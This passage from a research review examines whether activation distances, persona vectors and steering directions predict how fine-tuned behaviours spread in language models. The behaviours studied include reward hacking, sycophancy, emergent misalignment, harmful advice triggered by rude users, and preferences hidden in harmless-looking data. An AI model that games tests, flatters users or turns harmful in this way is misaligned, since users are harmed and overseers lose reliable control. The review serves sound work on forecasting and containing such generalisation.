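A good distance would have correlations near −1, and a good direction would have correlations near +1. Distance was close to useless, with correlations from −0.23 to +0.07, even though binning usually makes a correlation look stronger. The versions did differ internally. By Li and colleagues' measure, the added tokens alone reproduced 31% to 64% of the variance in the models' activations. Much of that change in activations affected harm without consistently moving the prompt closer to or farther from the training data.

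Testing one wording of a question is therefore not enough, and developers cannot use distance to choose which other wordings to test. Li and colleagues say it is unclear why distance seems to predict spread only between prompts with different meanings.

### A direction fitted to the outcomes

The fitted direction in the last column keeps information that a distance discards. Two prompts can be equally far from the centroid but on opposite sides of it, and one side may be much more harmful than the other. Let x be a prompt's activation, μ the centroid of the training data and y the harm score of the fine-tuned model's answer. Li and colleagues use the 822 prompts to find the vector v that minimises

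average of [(x − μ) · v − y]² + α|v|²

This is ridge regression. The second term keeps the weights small, which is necessary because the activations have thousands of dimensions and there are only 822 prompts. Its strength, α, is chosen by cross-validation, fitting on some prompts and checking the error on others. The prediction for a new prompt is (x − μ) · v.

Suppose x − μ is (1, 0) for a prompt with a harm score of 60, and (0, 1) for one with a score of 20. Both prompts are at a Euclidean distance of 1 from the centroid, even though their scores differ. With a very small α, the fitted direction is about (60, 20), so a new prompt with x − μ = (0.5, 0.5) gets a predicted score of about 40.

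The fitted direction correlated positively with harm in all six tests, from 0.33 to 0.75, and beat the other two predictors every time. But Li and colleagues needed harm scores from the fine-tuned model to fit it, so developers cannot use it to predict harm before training. They could use it after a round of testing to estimate harm on prompts outside the test set.

Li and colleagues present the regression as an extension of distance, but the two make different predictions near the training data. The distance account predicts the most harm for a prompt at the centroid. The regression has no constant term, so it predicts a score of 0 for that prompt and scores that keep rising with distance in the direction of v. Its success is evidence that the original activations contain information about later harm, but only weak evidence that harm depends on closeness to the training data.

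### Predicting scores with Lasso regression

Zhang and colleagues reached a similar result without using the centroid at all. They chose 150 random directions in the activation space of the original model. For each question, they calculated the squared projection of its activation a on each direction d:

feature = (a · d)²

They then fitted a Lasso regression to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be on a scale from 0 to 100. Lasso penalises the total size of the weights and sets many of them to zero. The true score for each question was an average over 50 or 100 answers. The table gives cross-validated results for three combinations of training data and test questions, using Qwen models with 32 billion parameters and activations from the last layer. The errors are root mean squares, in points.

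| Training data and test questions | R², last token | R², average of prompt tokens | Error, last token | Error, average of prompt tokens | Error of guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky finance, 1,414 general questions | 0.39 | 0.44 | 20.6 | 19.7 | 26.5 |
| Risky finance, 320 harmfulness questions | 0.49 | 0.52 | 17.1 | 16.4 | 24.1 |
| Insecure code, 320 harmfulness questions | 0.38 | 0.22 | 18.6 | 20.8 | 24.0 |

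These figures are for single questions, so they are more comparable to the estimated 5% of variation that distance accounts for than to Li and colleagues' binned correlations. An R² between 0.22 and 0.52 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.47 to 0.72. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the scores 200 times, no shuffled version did as well. Still, the typical error is large, at 17 to 20 points, so a question with a predicted score of 70 could easily have a true score of 50 or 90.

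The regression had two advantages in this comparison. It was fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, whereas distance used no outcomes, and averaging many answers removed noise that remained in Li and colleagues' single answers. Squared projections also tend to be larger for longer activation vectors, so the regression may be using vector length, which cosine distance ignores.

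More importantly, the regression's features include nothing about the training prompts, so it may be learning which questions tend to draw harmful answers from any model whose safety training has weakened. Another of Zhang and colleagues' results is consistent with this. They compared the harmlessness scores of fine-tuned models, question by question, with those of the pre-trained model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions safely. The average correlation was 0.30 on both the general and the harmfulness questions. This is at least as high as the estimate for distance on single prompts, though the models and questions differ.

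The training data must matter as well, because the questions that drew the most harmful answers differed between datasets. Fitting the regression on a model trained on financial advice and testing it on one trained on insecure code would show how much the forecast depends on the data. If the regression still predicted well, a developer could use it before fine-tuning on a new dataset, at least with the same original model.

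Zhang and colleagues did use the training prompts in a separate analysis, which supports part of the argument for distance. They found the main directions in which the training prompts' activations vary and subtracted the centroid from each test question's activation. They then measured the overlap, which is the fraction of the resulting vector's length that lies along those directions. If that vector is (3, 4) and the training prompts vary only along the first axis, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. They also tested how well the changes that fine-tuning caused in the training prompts' activations could reproduce the change in the test question's activation.

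The more a question overlapped with the training prompts, the more its internal changes resembled theirs. At layer 32, with 128 directions and last-token activations, overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in this similarity, compared with 3% for random directions. It accounted for only 26% at the last layer, and for 25% at layer 32 when activations were averaged over all the prompt's tokens. So prompts that resemble the training data seem to undergo similar internal changes, as expected from the tangent-kernel argument. Whether the change produces a harmful answer also depends on the question, since the same shift could alter a reply about investing savings but leave a translation unchanged.

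## Distance between system prompts and spread across personas

A trained behaviour can also spread from one system prompt to another while the users' questions stay the same. Developers often fine-tune a model under a fixed system prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant" or a character description. The model then sometimes shows the new behaviour only under that prompt, and sometimes under almost any prompt. Zhao and colleagues tested whether a distance measured before training predicts which will happen.

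They propose an explanation called the Persona Hierarchy Model. The default persona is the helpful assistant a model plays when it has no system prompt. In their explanation, this persona is shared, so it keeps influencing the model even when a system prompt assigns another role. If the training prompt elicits a persona close to the default, fine-tuning changes the shared part and the behaviour spreads widely. If it elicits a distant persona, fine-tuning mostly changes something specific to that persona, and the behaviour stays within it.

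A small experiment by Zhao and colleagues motivated the idea. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to accept harmful requests when it had no system prompt, and it then accepted all of them. With a system prompt telling it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2%. Telling the original model to accept everything raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 76.1%. Default behaviour therefore partly persists despite contrary instructions, although this alone doesn't show that distance from the default matters.

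### Fifteen prompts and four behaviours

The main experiment used 15 system prompts for training. Most describe a role, such as an angel, a secretary or an amnesiac. Under each prompt, Zhao and colleagues trained separate models to show one of four behaviours:

- mentioning goblins, a habit that some of OpenAI's own models had picked up by accident, as the company describes in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*;
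- reasoning more briefly about maths problems;
- sycophancy, measured as confirming a user's wrong answer to a greatest-common-divisor problem;
- reward hacking, here writing code that passes the tests shown in the question but fails hidden ones.

They did this for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gave 120 fine-tuned models, and tested each one under its own prompt and many others.

To measure distance, they first calculate a persona vector for each system prompt s. (Other researchers use this term for the direction of a single trait, but here it is an average activation.) At layer ℓ, it is

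μ_ℓ(s) = (1/N) × sum over N texts x of h_ℓ(s, x)

where h_ℓ(s, x) is the original model's activation at the final input token when it reads web text x under prompt s. The distance to the default persona is then

d(s) = average over the chosen layers of [1 − cos(μ_ℓ(s), μ_ℓ(default))]

The chosen layers are 11 to 19 of 36 in Qwen and 6 to 14 of 32 in Llama.

For the outcome, let B(t; s) be how often a model trained under prompt s shows the behaviour under prompt t. The earlier definition of narrowness then becomes

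narrowness(s) = B(s; s) − average of B(t; s) over the other prompts t

Reasoning length isn't a rate, so the measure for it is the percentage by which responses are shorter under the training prompt than under the others.

### The correlation with narrowness

Behaviours trained farther from the default persona spread less. Zhao and colleagues correlated distance with narrowness for each of the four behaviours, then averaged the results. The mean Pearson correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, and the mean Spearman correlation was 0.60 for Qwen and 0.47 for Llama.

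The abstract describes the 0.72 as a positive correlation between narrowness and *similarity* to the default, but the results and the explanation both relate narrowness to *distance* from it. The abstract's wording therefore appears to be a mistake.

These figures are for individual training prompts, whereas Li and colleagues' correlation of about −0.73 was for bins of 20 prompts. But each narrowness score is an average over many responses and test prompts, which removes a lot of noise. There are also only 15 training prompts, so a correlation of 0.72 for a single behaviour would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.33 to 0.90.

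Averaging over four behaviours provides less evidence than four independent tests would. Zhao and colleagues treat the four datasets as independent, but the distance is calculated without reference to the behaviour, so all four use essentially the same set of distances. Some other property of the prompts, such as their length or how unusual they are, could produce the same correlation in all four datasets. Testing 15 new prompts would therefore be more informative than testing a fifth behaviour.

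The Pearson correlation is higher than the Spearman correlation in both models, possibly because of a few prompts at the extremes. If so, distance would be less useful for ordering the prompts in between. Zhao and colleagues warn that the strength of the relationship varies between datasets and that it may not be linear. They recommend using distance to predict which training prompts will give relatively narrow behaviour, but not as a calibrated estimate of how far a behaviour will spread.

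### How broadly, but not where

Li and colleagues measure the distance from the training prompts to each test prompt. The distance here is from the training prompt to the default persona. Because this gives each fine-tuned model one number that is the same for every test prompt, it can predict how broadly a behaviour will spread but not where.

Suppose a model trained under the angel prompt mentions goblins in 80% of its responses under that prompt, and a developer tests it in two other roles. It might mention goblins in 40% of responses as a counsellor and 0% as a cyborg, or in 20% of responses in each role. Narrowness is 60 points in both cases, and the distance is also the same.

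It isn't obvious why distance from the default should predict spread to *other* personas. One possible reason is a shared default persona. A simpler one is that the default may lie near the middle of all the prompts, so any prompt close to it is also fairly close to most of the test prompts. The correlation would then follow from ordinary similarity between training and test contexts. Zhao and colleagues tested each model under many prompts, so they could check this, but they correlate narrowness only with distance from the default.

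*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), from which Zhao and colleagues take the idea of a default persona, provides some evidence against the simpler explanation. Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles and looked for the main directions along which the resulting activations differed. Along the most important direction, the default assistant was almost at one end, near roles such as reviewer and consultant, while bards and ghosts were at the other. It was nearer the middle on the other leading directions. If the same holds for the 15 training prompts, the default is not at their centre. However, Lu and colleagues averaged activations over the model's responses, while Zhao and colleagues recorded them just before the response began, so the personas may be arranged differently in the two studies.

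*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a model on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model showed no emergent misalignment without a system prompt, but it did under "You are evil" and, to some degree, under "You write insecure code". One would expect this if behaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training prompt.

Dubiński and colleagues found a messier pattern. They trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They excluded one copy that still took on the persona without a system prompt, and asked the other nine their name in the answer format used for the biographical data. These copies almost never answered "Hitler" without a system prompt, but nearly always did under the training prompt. Under "When roleplaying,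 be funny!", some copies never answered "Hitler", while others did in up to 90% of responses. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought out the persona.

That last result may not contradict a distance account, since two prompts with opposite meanings can share most of their words and have similar activations. Nobody has reported the distances between these prompts. The variation between copies is harder to explain by distance. The copies started from the same model and differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, so any distance calculated before fine-tuning is identical for all of them and could at best predict their average.

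### Which tokens the behaviour depends on

Zhao and colleagues also looked for the source of narrow and broad behaviour inside the model, using a method called activation patching. They ran a fine-tuned model on a question and replaced its activations at one layer with those of the original model on the same input. If the behaviour then became rarer, it depended on the activations they had replaced. They did this separately for two groups of tokens:

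- the prefix, which contains the system prompt and the marker that opens the user's turn;
- the assistant header, a few tokens after the user's question that tell the model to start its reply and are the same under every system prompt.

When a model mentioned goblins mainly under its training prompt, patching the prefix removed much of the behaviour, while patching the header did little. The effects were reversed in the model trained to mention goblins as a "helpful assistant", which mentioned them broadly. For reward hacking, patching the header had a larger effect in most models, but the prefix mattered more as the behaviour became narrower. In one model trained under the helpful-assistant prompt, patching the header at layer 16 alone cut reward hacking from 72% to 46%.

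This suggests a reason for the correlation with distance. The final input token, where Zhao and colleagues measure the persona vector, is normally the last token of the assistant header. If a system prompt barely changes the activation there, fine-tuning that acts on this activation will have much the same effect when the prompt is absent. If the prompt changes the activation a lot, fine-tuning can tie the new behaviour to that difference. The tangent-kernel argument leads to the same prediction. But patching shows only where a finished model's behaviour depends on its activations, and the comparison with narrowness covers just two of the four behaviours.

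### Training first without a system prompt

A correlation across prompts can't show that distance affects spread, so Zhao and colleagues tried to change the distance. In one experiment they first trained a behaviour with no system prompt, then trained the same or another behaviour under a system prompt. The initial training made the second behaviour less narrow for every combination of behaviours, averaged over three system prompts.

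The table shows the percentage of responses with the behaviour when both stages taught the same one. The figures for other prompts are averages.

| Behaviour | Tested under | First stage only | Second stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | Second-stage prompt | 40.2 | 63.8 | 72.8 |
| Goblins | Other prompts | 46.4 | 0.4 | 68.0 |
| Sycophancy | Second-stage prompt | 60.5 | 67.1 | 77.5 |
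| Sycophancy | Other prompts | 52.3 | 46.1 | 70.8 |
| Reward hacking | Second-stage prompt | 74.2 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| Reward hacking | Other prompts | 64.5 | 27.0 | 71.0 |

For goblins, narrowness falls from about 63 points to 5. Much of that fall is unsurprising, because the first stage had already taught the model to mention goblins under other prompts. It is fairer to compare only what the second stage added, which raised the rate of goblin mentions by 32.6 points under its own prompt and by 21.6 points under other prompts. That difference is 11 points, compared with 63 without the first stage. The second stage's effect therefore did spread much more after the first stage, but the drop in narrowness overstates the increase.

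Training different behaviours in the two stages avoids this problem. After a first stage of training on goblins, the narrowness of sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points, even though the goblin data does not train a model to confirm wrong answers. The goblin stage had also moved the second-stage prompts closer to the default persona. The size of the effect varied between pairs of behaviours.

### Moving a persona towards the default

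The other experiment deliberately changed the distance. Zhao and colleagues took a system prompt and trained the model to respond under it as it would with no system prompt, using 8,000 web texts unrelated to the four behaviours. They then trained a behaviour under that prompt as before. Narrowness fell in all nine combinations of prompt and behaviour. For reward hacking, it fell from 34.6 to 2.0 points under a prompt describing a competitive person, and from 18.5 to −0.1 under one describing a nerdy, playful mentor.

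This training might have made the behaviour spread more widely for reasons unrelated to distance. To check, Zhao and colleagues trained the playful mentor to respond like other personas, and also trained one unrelated persona (an echo of extinct societies) to respond like another (the amnesiac). For every row below, they then trained the behaviour under the playful mentor prompt.

| First-stage training | Distance to default | Goblin narrowness | Sycophancy narrowness | Reward-hacking narrowness |
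|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor responds like default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor responds like amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Mentor responds like angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Mentor responds like competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Echo responds like amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Overall, the results support distance as a predictor of spread. The default target produced the smallest distance and the lowest narrowness for all three behaviours. Teaching the mentor to imitate other personas also brought it closer to the default and had intermediate effects. The unrelated training barely changed the distance and did not make goblins or reward hacking spread more.

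However, it cut the narrowness of sycophancy by 9.1 points, almost half of the 20.4-point cut from the default target, so some of the effect on sycophancy probably comes from extra training of any kind. Distance also does not predict how the three intermediate targets rank on narrowness. Of the three, the competitor target left the mentor farthest from the default, yet it gave the lowest narrowness for goblins. The differences between these targets are small enough that chance could explain them.

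The goblin result is the clearest sign that something besides distance matters. Aligning the mentor with the default removed 94% of the distance, but narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 points. This may be because Zhao and colleagues generated the goblin data using almost the same mentor prompt, plus an instruction to mention goblins. The training answers may share a playful style that keeps them associated with the prompt even after its persona vector has moved.

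Training a model to respond under the mentor prompt as if there were no prompt teaches it to ignore the prompt. A behaviour trained under an ignored prompt should spread widely, so a small distance may be another sign that the model ignores the prompt rather than the cause of the spread. To separate these explanations, one would have to change the persona vector without changing the responses, or the reverse.

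### Protecting the default persona during training

If spread depends on changes to a shared persona, preventing those changes should contain it. Zhao and colleagues test this with persona-preserving regularization, which adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = task loss + average KL(original model's responses, new model's responses), both with no system prompt

They trained Qwen3-4B under "You are a helpful assistant", a prompt from which behaviours normally spread widely. The penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5% of responses, and reward hacking from 69.5% to 10.7%. Both behaviours became slightly more common under the training prompt. The penalty applies only when there is no system prompt, yet it also reduced spread to personas that the training never mentioned, which supports the idea of a shared component. In reinforcement learning, standard training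 led to reward hacking in 42–55% of responses. The penalty reduced this to at most 0.2% under all four prompts tested and kept most of the gain in accuracy. But it also suppressed hacking under the training prompt, so this result doesn't show that the penalty can confine a behaviour to that prompt.

Zhao and colleagues also applied the method to emergent misalignment. They trained Llama on risky financial advice under four unusual system messages and asked it general questions. Without the penalty, narrowness ranged from 8.2 points for a message giving a session number to 39.3 points for one assigning the role of a homunculus (an artificial being made by alchemy). With the penalty, it ranged from 56.6 to 65.4 points.

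The penalty doesn't alter the original model, so the distance measured before training stays the same while narrowness changes by as much as 64 points in the goblin and reward-hacking tests. A forecast based on distance alone therefore holds only for a particular training method. A developer who adds this penalty, or examples of normal behaviour under other prompts, would need a new forecast.

### Characters that resemble the persona

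*Story Imprinting* (2026) also studies where a behaviour appears, but does so by fine-tuning models on short synthetic stories about people. In ordinary chats, the fine-tuned models often behaved like the characters. In one dataset, 100 of 6,000 stories showed a helpful character who starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. After training on this dataset, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. In another dataset, a character's body language suggested a liking for spreadsheet tasks. After training, Kimi-K2.6 chose such tasks over giving emotional support 66% of the time, up from 36%.

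To find out which characters have the most influence, the researchers put two types in the same dataset, with 4,000 stories each. When told not to do something, helpful characters start talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows. A second version swaps the animals, in case one habit is easier to learn. In chats, Kimi-K2.6 showed the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10%. The gap shrank to about 30% against 20% when polite people asking for help replaced the dismissive characters. The researchers call this preference for similar characters the affinity effect.

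The effect also depends on the persona the model is playing. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, the dismissive characters' habit became the more common one. A sarcastic prompt did the same for the sarcastic characters' habit, but saboteur and peer prompts had weaker effects and mostly suppressed the helpful characters' habit. The pattern broadly held in DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, a model with no assistant training, when example dialogues elicited a helpful or dismissive persona.

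They then varied the resemblance in steps. One character type in the stories was sarcastic, used numbered lists and ended every reply with a sentence in French. The researchers tested the trained model with no system prompt, then with prompts that asked for one, two or all three of these features and explicitly ruled out the rest. As the persona gained features, it showed that character's habit more often, though not at every step, and the ordinary helpful character's habit less often. The sarcastic character's habit was already dominant with two features, whether they added sarcasm or French first.

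This experiment is a good test of the idea that similarity governs spread, because only the persona changes while the model and its training stay the same. But the researchers varied similarity by designing characters and prompts, and did not measure it in activations. They suggest that the habit appears when the model's internal state after the trigger resembles its state at the same point in the stories, and they deliberately leave open how to calculate that resemblance. It is unknown whether cosine distance would order the steps correctly.

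An ordinary distance might well predict poorly here, because a story about two people and a chat with an AI differ in format, vocabulary and speaker, and these differences could outweigh the one between a helpful and a dismissive manner. In preliminary experiments, stories about AIs did not influence the assistant significantly more than stories about humans. A useful measure would have to give little weight to whether a character is an AI or a human, and much more to how the character behaves.

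It would also have to reflect some unexpected features. In another experiment, two sets of stories differed only in the university named on mugs, sweatshirts and diplomas. GPT-4.1 picked up the habits of characters linked to elite universities in 49.6% of conversations, compared with 21.7% for the other characters. The researchers conclude that the model represents its assistant persona as more like people from elite universities, but they infer this similarity from the spread itself, so the result can't be evidence that similarity predicts spread. Measuring similarity separately, from the model's activations, would test that prediction.

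In *The Persona Selection Model*, a popular account of how assistants get their character, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the assistant. The findings also complicate this account, because stories about other people are not direct evidence about which character the assistant is, and few characters in ordinary text can have combined a helpful manner with a habit of mentioning bees when told not to do something.

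These results are also in some tension with the Persona Hierarchy Model. If behaviours learned close to the default persona spread everywhere, a habit learned from helpful, assistant-like characters should also appear when the model plays a dismissive role. But the dismissive persona mostly showed the dismissive characters' habit. The training data may explain the difference. The stories paired the same trigger with a different response for each kind of character, which taught the model to tell them apart. Zhao and colleagues trained each behaviour under one prompt, with no contrasting examples.

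## Predicting which trait appears: directions in activation space

A distance between prompts doesn't depend on the answers a model is trained to give. Zhao and colleagues' distances were the same whether they then trained a model to mention goblins or to cheat on coding tests. To forecast which trait will appear, a measure must also account for the training answers, and researchers have tried to do this with directions in activation space.

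A direction is a vector from a model's activations without a trait to its activations with it. If the training answers lie further along a direction for sycophancy than the model's usual answers, training on them will probably make the model more sycophantic. Repeating the comparison for other traits gives a ranking of the traits the model might learn. A developer can extract most of the directions below from the original model, whereas Li and colleagues could fit their direction for reworded questions only after scoring the fine-tuned model.

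### Persona vectors and the projection difference

The best-known method comes from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). Each persona vector is the direction in activation space for a single trait, such as evil. Extracting one takes three steps.

1. Have the original model answer the same questions under system prompts that call for the trait and under others that call for its opposite.
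2. At each layer, average the activations over each kind of answer and subtract the second average from the first.
3. Add each layer's vector to the model's activations while it answers new questions, and keep the one that changes the trait most. Researchers call this kind of addition steering.

To forecast what a dataset will teach, they compare its answers with those the model would have given anyway. The projection difference is

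ΔP = average over the training examples of [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] · v / |v|

Here v is the persona vector, y is the dataset's answer to prompt x, y′ is the original model's own answer, and a is the average activation over an answer.

Suppose answers with the trait have an average activation of (5, 4) and answers with its opposite (2, 0). Then v is (3, 4), its length is 5, and v/|v| is (0.6, 0.8). Two datasets answer the same two prompts differently:

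| Prompt | Model's own answer | Answer in dataset A | Answer in dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | (6, 2) | (5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (3, 0) | (3, 5) | (2.5, 0.25) |

The answers in dataset A differ from the model's own by (2, 1) and (0, 5). Their projections on the direction are 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 and 0.8 × 5 = 4, so the average, ΔP, is 3. For dataset B, the projections are 0.2 and −0.1, which gives a ΔP of 0.05. Dataset A should therefore strengthen the trait much more, although a distance between prompts could not distinguish the two datasets.

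Subtracting the model's own answers removes the effect of the topic. For example, questions about poisons might produce activations far along an evil direction even when the model answers them responsibly.

Chen and colleagues found that persona vectors predict how fine-tuning shifts a model's traits. Nadaf (2026) summarises the limits they acknowledge in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Negative traits tend to move together, so a high projection on one trait's vector may reflect another trait. When Chen and colleagues used the vectors to monitor a model's responses, the correlations came mostly from differences between types of prompt and were weaker within a single type. A correlation across training sets could be inflated in the same way if some sets are blatantly harmful and others ordinary.

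The directions seem to form early in pre-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors extracted at that stage still steer the same trait in the finished model.

### A test on 265 values

In *Where do LLM values come from*, Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026) tested the idea on 265 values, such as luxury and trauma responsiveness. They scored each model on 43,960 questions that each implicitly make it choose between two values. They then projected the training data onto a vector for each value and checked whether the values with the highest average projections rose most in the model's ranking of values.

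For ordinary fine-tuning, they subtracted the activations for the original model's own answers, as Chen and colleagues do. For direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the preferred one. They compared these differences with gradients and with vectors from a separate text model.

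Activations gave the most consistent positive correlations, although the text model did better on ordinary fine-tuning. On a dataset of buggy code, the text model failed to predict that some safety-related values would fall, but activations predicted the changes moderately well. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels report a correlation of 0.741 between predicted and actual changes for the DPO stage of Olmo-3-7B. Using only 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions. However, the method failed on some datasets, and they call the overall results "somewhat inconclusive".

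Many of the 265 values also change together, depending on whether the model becomes more or less willing to refuse requests. A forecast that gets this change right will correlate well with the full set of outcomes, and one that gets it wrong will correlate negatively, so each dataset provides little more than one independent test. Sun, Conmy and Engels found that their forecasts sometimes but not always beat a ranking based on refusal alone.

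The forecasts also provide little information about how strong a change will be. They did not indicate how openly misaligned Llama models would become after training on harmful advice. A positive projection does not mean that a value will rise, because the vectors share a large component that many datasets align with, so only comparisons between values are informative.

One experiment supports averaging over a dataset. Training Olmo on only the safer half of a collection of chats made it safer than training on the whole collection, presumably because the other half cancelled part of the effect.

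### Adding the average activation of the training data

Wang and colleagues do not specify a trait vector in advance. Their forecast, introduced earlier, comes from adding the training data's average activation to the original model's activations while it answers test questions:

new activation = a + α × h

Here h is that average at a given layer, and α sets the strength. The developer still has to know which behaviour to ask about.

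Neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o could detect the preferences hidden in the harmless-looking datasets. The method detected the preference for pandas in Qwen2.5-32B but underestimated its rate. It predicted 23.2%, about 40 percentage points below the 63.4% measured after fine-tuning. The shortfall for Ronald Reagan in Qwen3-14B was 76 points.

Increasing the strength does not solve this. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named Reagan when Wang and colleagues calculated h from different numbers of training examples.

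| Examples used | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.4% | 15.6% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 9.4% | 18.8% | 21.4% | 3.2% |
| 256 | 9.4% | 16.6% | 17.6% | 10.0% |

When the fixed vector is added at a strength of 3, the model begins to produce repetitive nonsense. Fine-tuning can raise a preference to 98% and leave the text coherent, but adding the vector makes the text incoherent long before the preference gets that high. However, four examples are enough to detect the upward trend.

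The method's wrong prediction for New York City also has a partial explanation. Qwen3-14B's preference for the city fell to 3.4% after fine-tuning on the New York data, but it fell further, to 0.8%, after fine-tuning on ordinary data. Most of the fall was therefore a general effect of fine-tuning, which the New York data slightly counteracted. A dataset's average activation may reflect what is special about that dataset but not the effects that any fine-tuning would have.

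Wang and colleagues also predicted how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers after training on four datasets that contained no openly harmful text. The original rate was 40.75%.

| Training data | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, some on safety topics | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Instructions, none on safety topics | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

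All four rates rose, as predicted, and the predicted order was correct within each pair of datasets. Across all four datasets, however, the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual orders was −0.6. This may be chance, given so few datasets and such small changes, but it gives no reason to trust the method for comparing different kinds of data.

For the instructions without safety topics, only adding the average activation raised the unsafe rate. For the instructions with safety topics, subtracting their average raised the rate as much as adding it did (48.00% at a strength of −2 and 47.25% at 2). If that average pointed towards unsafe behaviour, subtracting it should have made the model safer. Persona vectors are less prone to this problem because they are computed as a difference between two sets of answers, which removes much of what the sets share, such as their format.

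The method's main advantage is speed. A forecast for the panda data took 449 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning.

### How training on one value changes others

A larger experiment compares directions with each other instead of with a dataset. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's document describing how its Claude models should behave. They trained four Olmo and Qwen models on 49 of these values, one value at a time, once with DPO and once with ordinary fine-tuning. They then measured all 66 values in each of the 392 resulting models, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values call for different actions.

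Let a be how closely the original model follows a value, from 0 to 1, and a′ how closely the fine-tuned model follows it. The effect of the training is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the remaining gap, so G is 0.5. A fall from 0.4 to 0.2 gives −0.5.

The forecast for a pair of values is the cosine similarity between their vectors. Liu and colleagues made these vectors in five ways and correlated the similarities with G, leaving out the effect of each value on itself. Comparing the written descriptions of the values gave a correlation of only 0.05. Comparing the text of example answers gave a much higher correlation, and the best methods based on activations, including persona vectors and gradients with respect to activations, reached 0.45.

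A correlation of 0.45 is useful but modest. If both quantities follow a bell curve, a forecast puts two randomly chosen effects in the right order about 65% of the time, compared with 52% for the descriptions. These figures are for individual pairs of values, so they aren't inflated by averaging, unlike the binned results on emergent misalignment. The example answers came from a general procedure, not from the training sets, so the forecast is about the value itself and can't distinguish a good dataset for teaching that value from a bad one.

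Liu and colleagues estimate that, because cosine similarity is symmetric, its correlation with the actual effects can't exceed about 0.89. They got this figure by correlating the actual effects with the average of the two effects in each pair (A on B and B on A), so each average includes the effect it is compared with. If the two effects have a correlation of r, this method gives about √((1 + r)/2), so 0.89 implies an r of only 0.58. Some of the disagreement is measurement noise, but training on A can evidently affect B quite differently from how training on B affects A.

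The similarities were strongly correlated between models (0.84 on average), so vectors extracted from a small model might help make predictions for a larger one.

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 sets of six values, then tested whether the model still followed the values after a message violating them was added to the conversation. Models whose six persona vectors were more similar followed their values better (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the descriptions did not significantly predict how well the models followed their values.

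### Predicting the side effects of steering

The problem of symmetry is easier to see in steering, which takes much less compute to test than fine-tuning. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards one behaviour at a time and measured the effect on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs had a significant side effect. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

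No similarity score can predict such a pair correctly. In their tests, similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A vector's similarity to the model's refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusals, so a vector that looks unrelated to safety can still weaken it.

Their alternative uses different vectors for the behaviour they steer and the one they want to predict:

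predicted effect of i on j = (W v_i) · r_j

Here v_i is the steering vector for behaviour i. The propagation map W is a matrix that estimates how a change at the steered layer will look a few layers later. The probe r_j is a linear rule that detects behaviour j at that later layer. Ong and colleagues fit the map and the probes on ordinary text from the unsteered model.

Suppose W leaves vectors unchanged, the steering vectors for thoroughness and uncertainty are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their probes are (1, −0.3) and (0.4, 1). The predicted effect of thoroughness on uncertainty is 0.4, and the predicted effect of uncertainty on thoroughness is −0.3. The cosine similarity of the steering vectors is 0 in either order.

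Among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was less good at predicting size, which depended mostly on how easily the affected behaviour changes under any steering.

However, steering adds the same vector to every prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning can change activations differently on different prompts and tie a behaviour to a particular prompt. The propagation map would need testing on fine-tuned models before anyone used it to forecast spread.

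*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of a connection. Models fine-tuned on text from a steered model always learned the steering vector, even when the trait did not appear in their answers. The trait carried over more strongly when steering with the same vector had a stronger effect. But ordinary training data, unlike text from a steered model, may not contain one clear vector to learn.

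### Is there a single misalignment direction?

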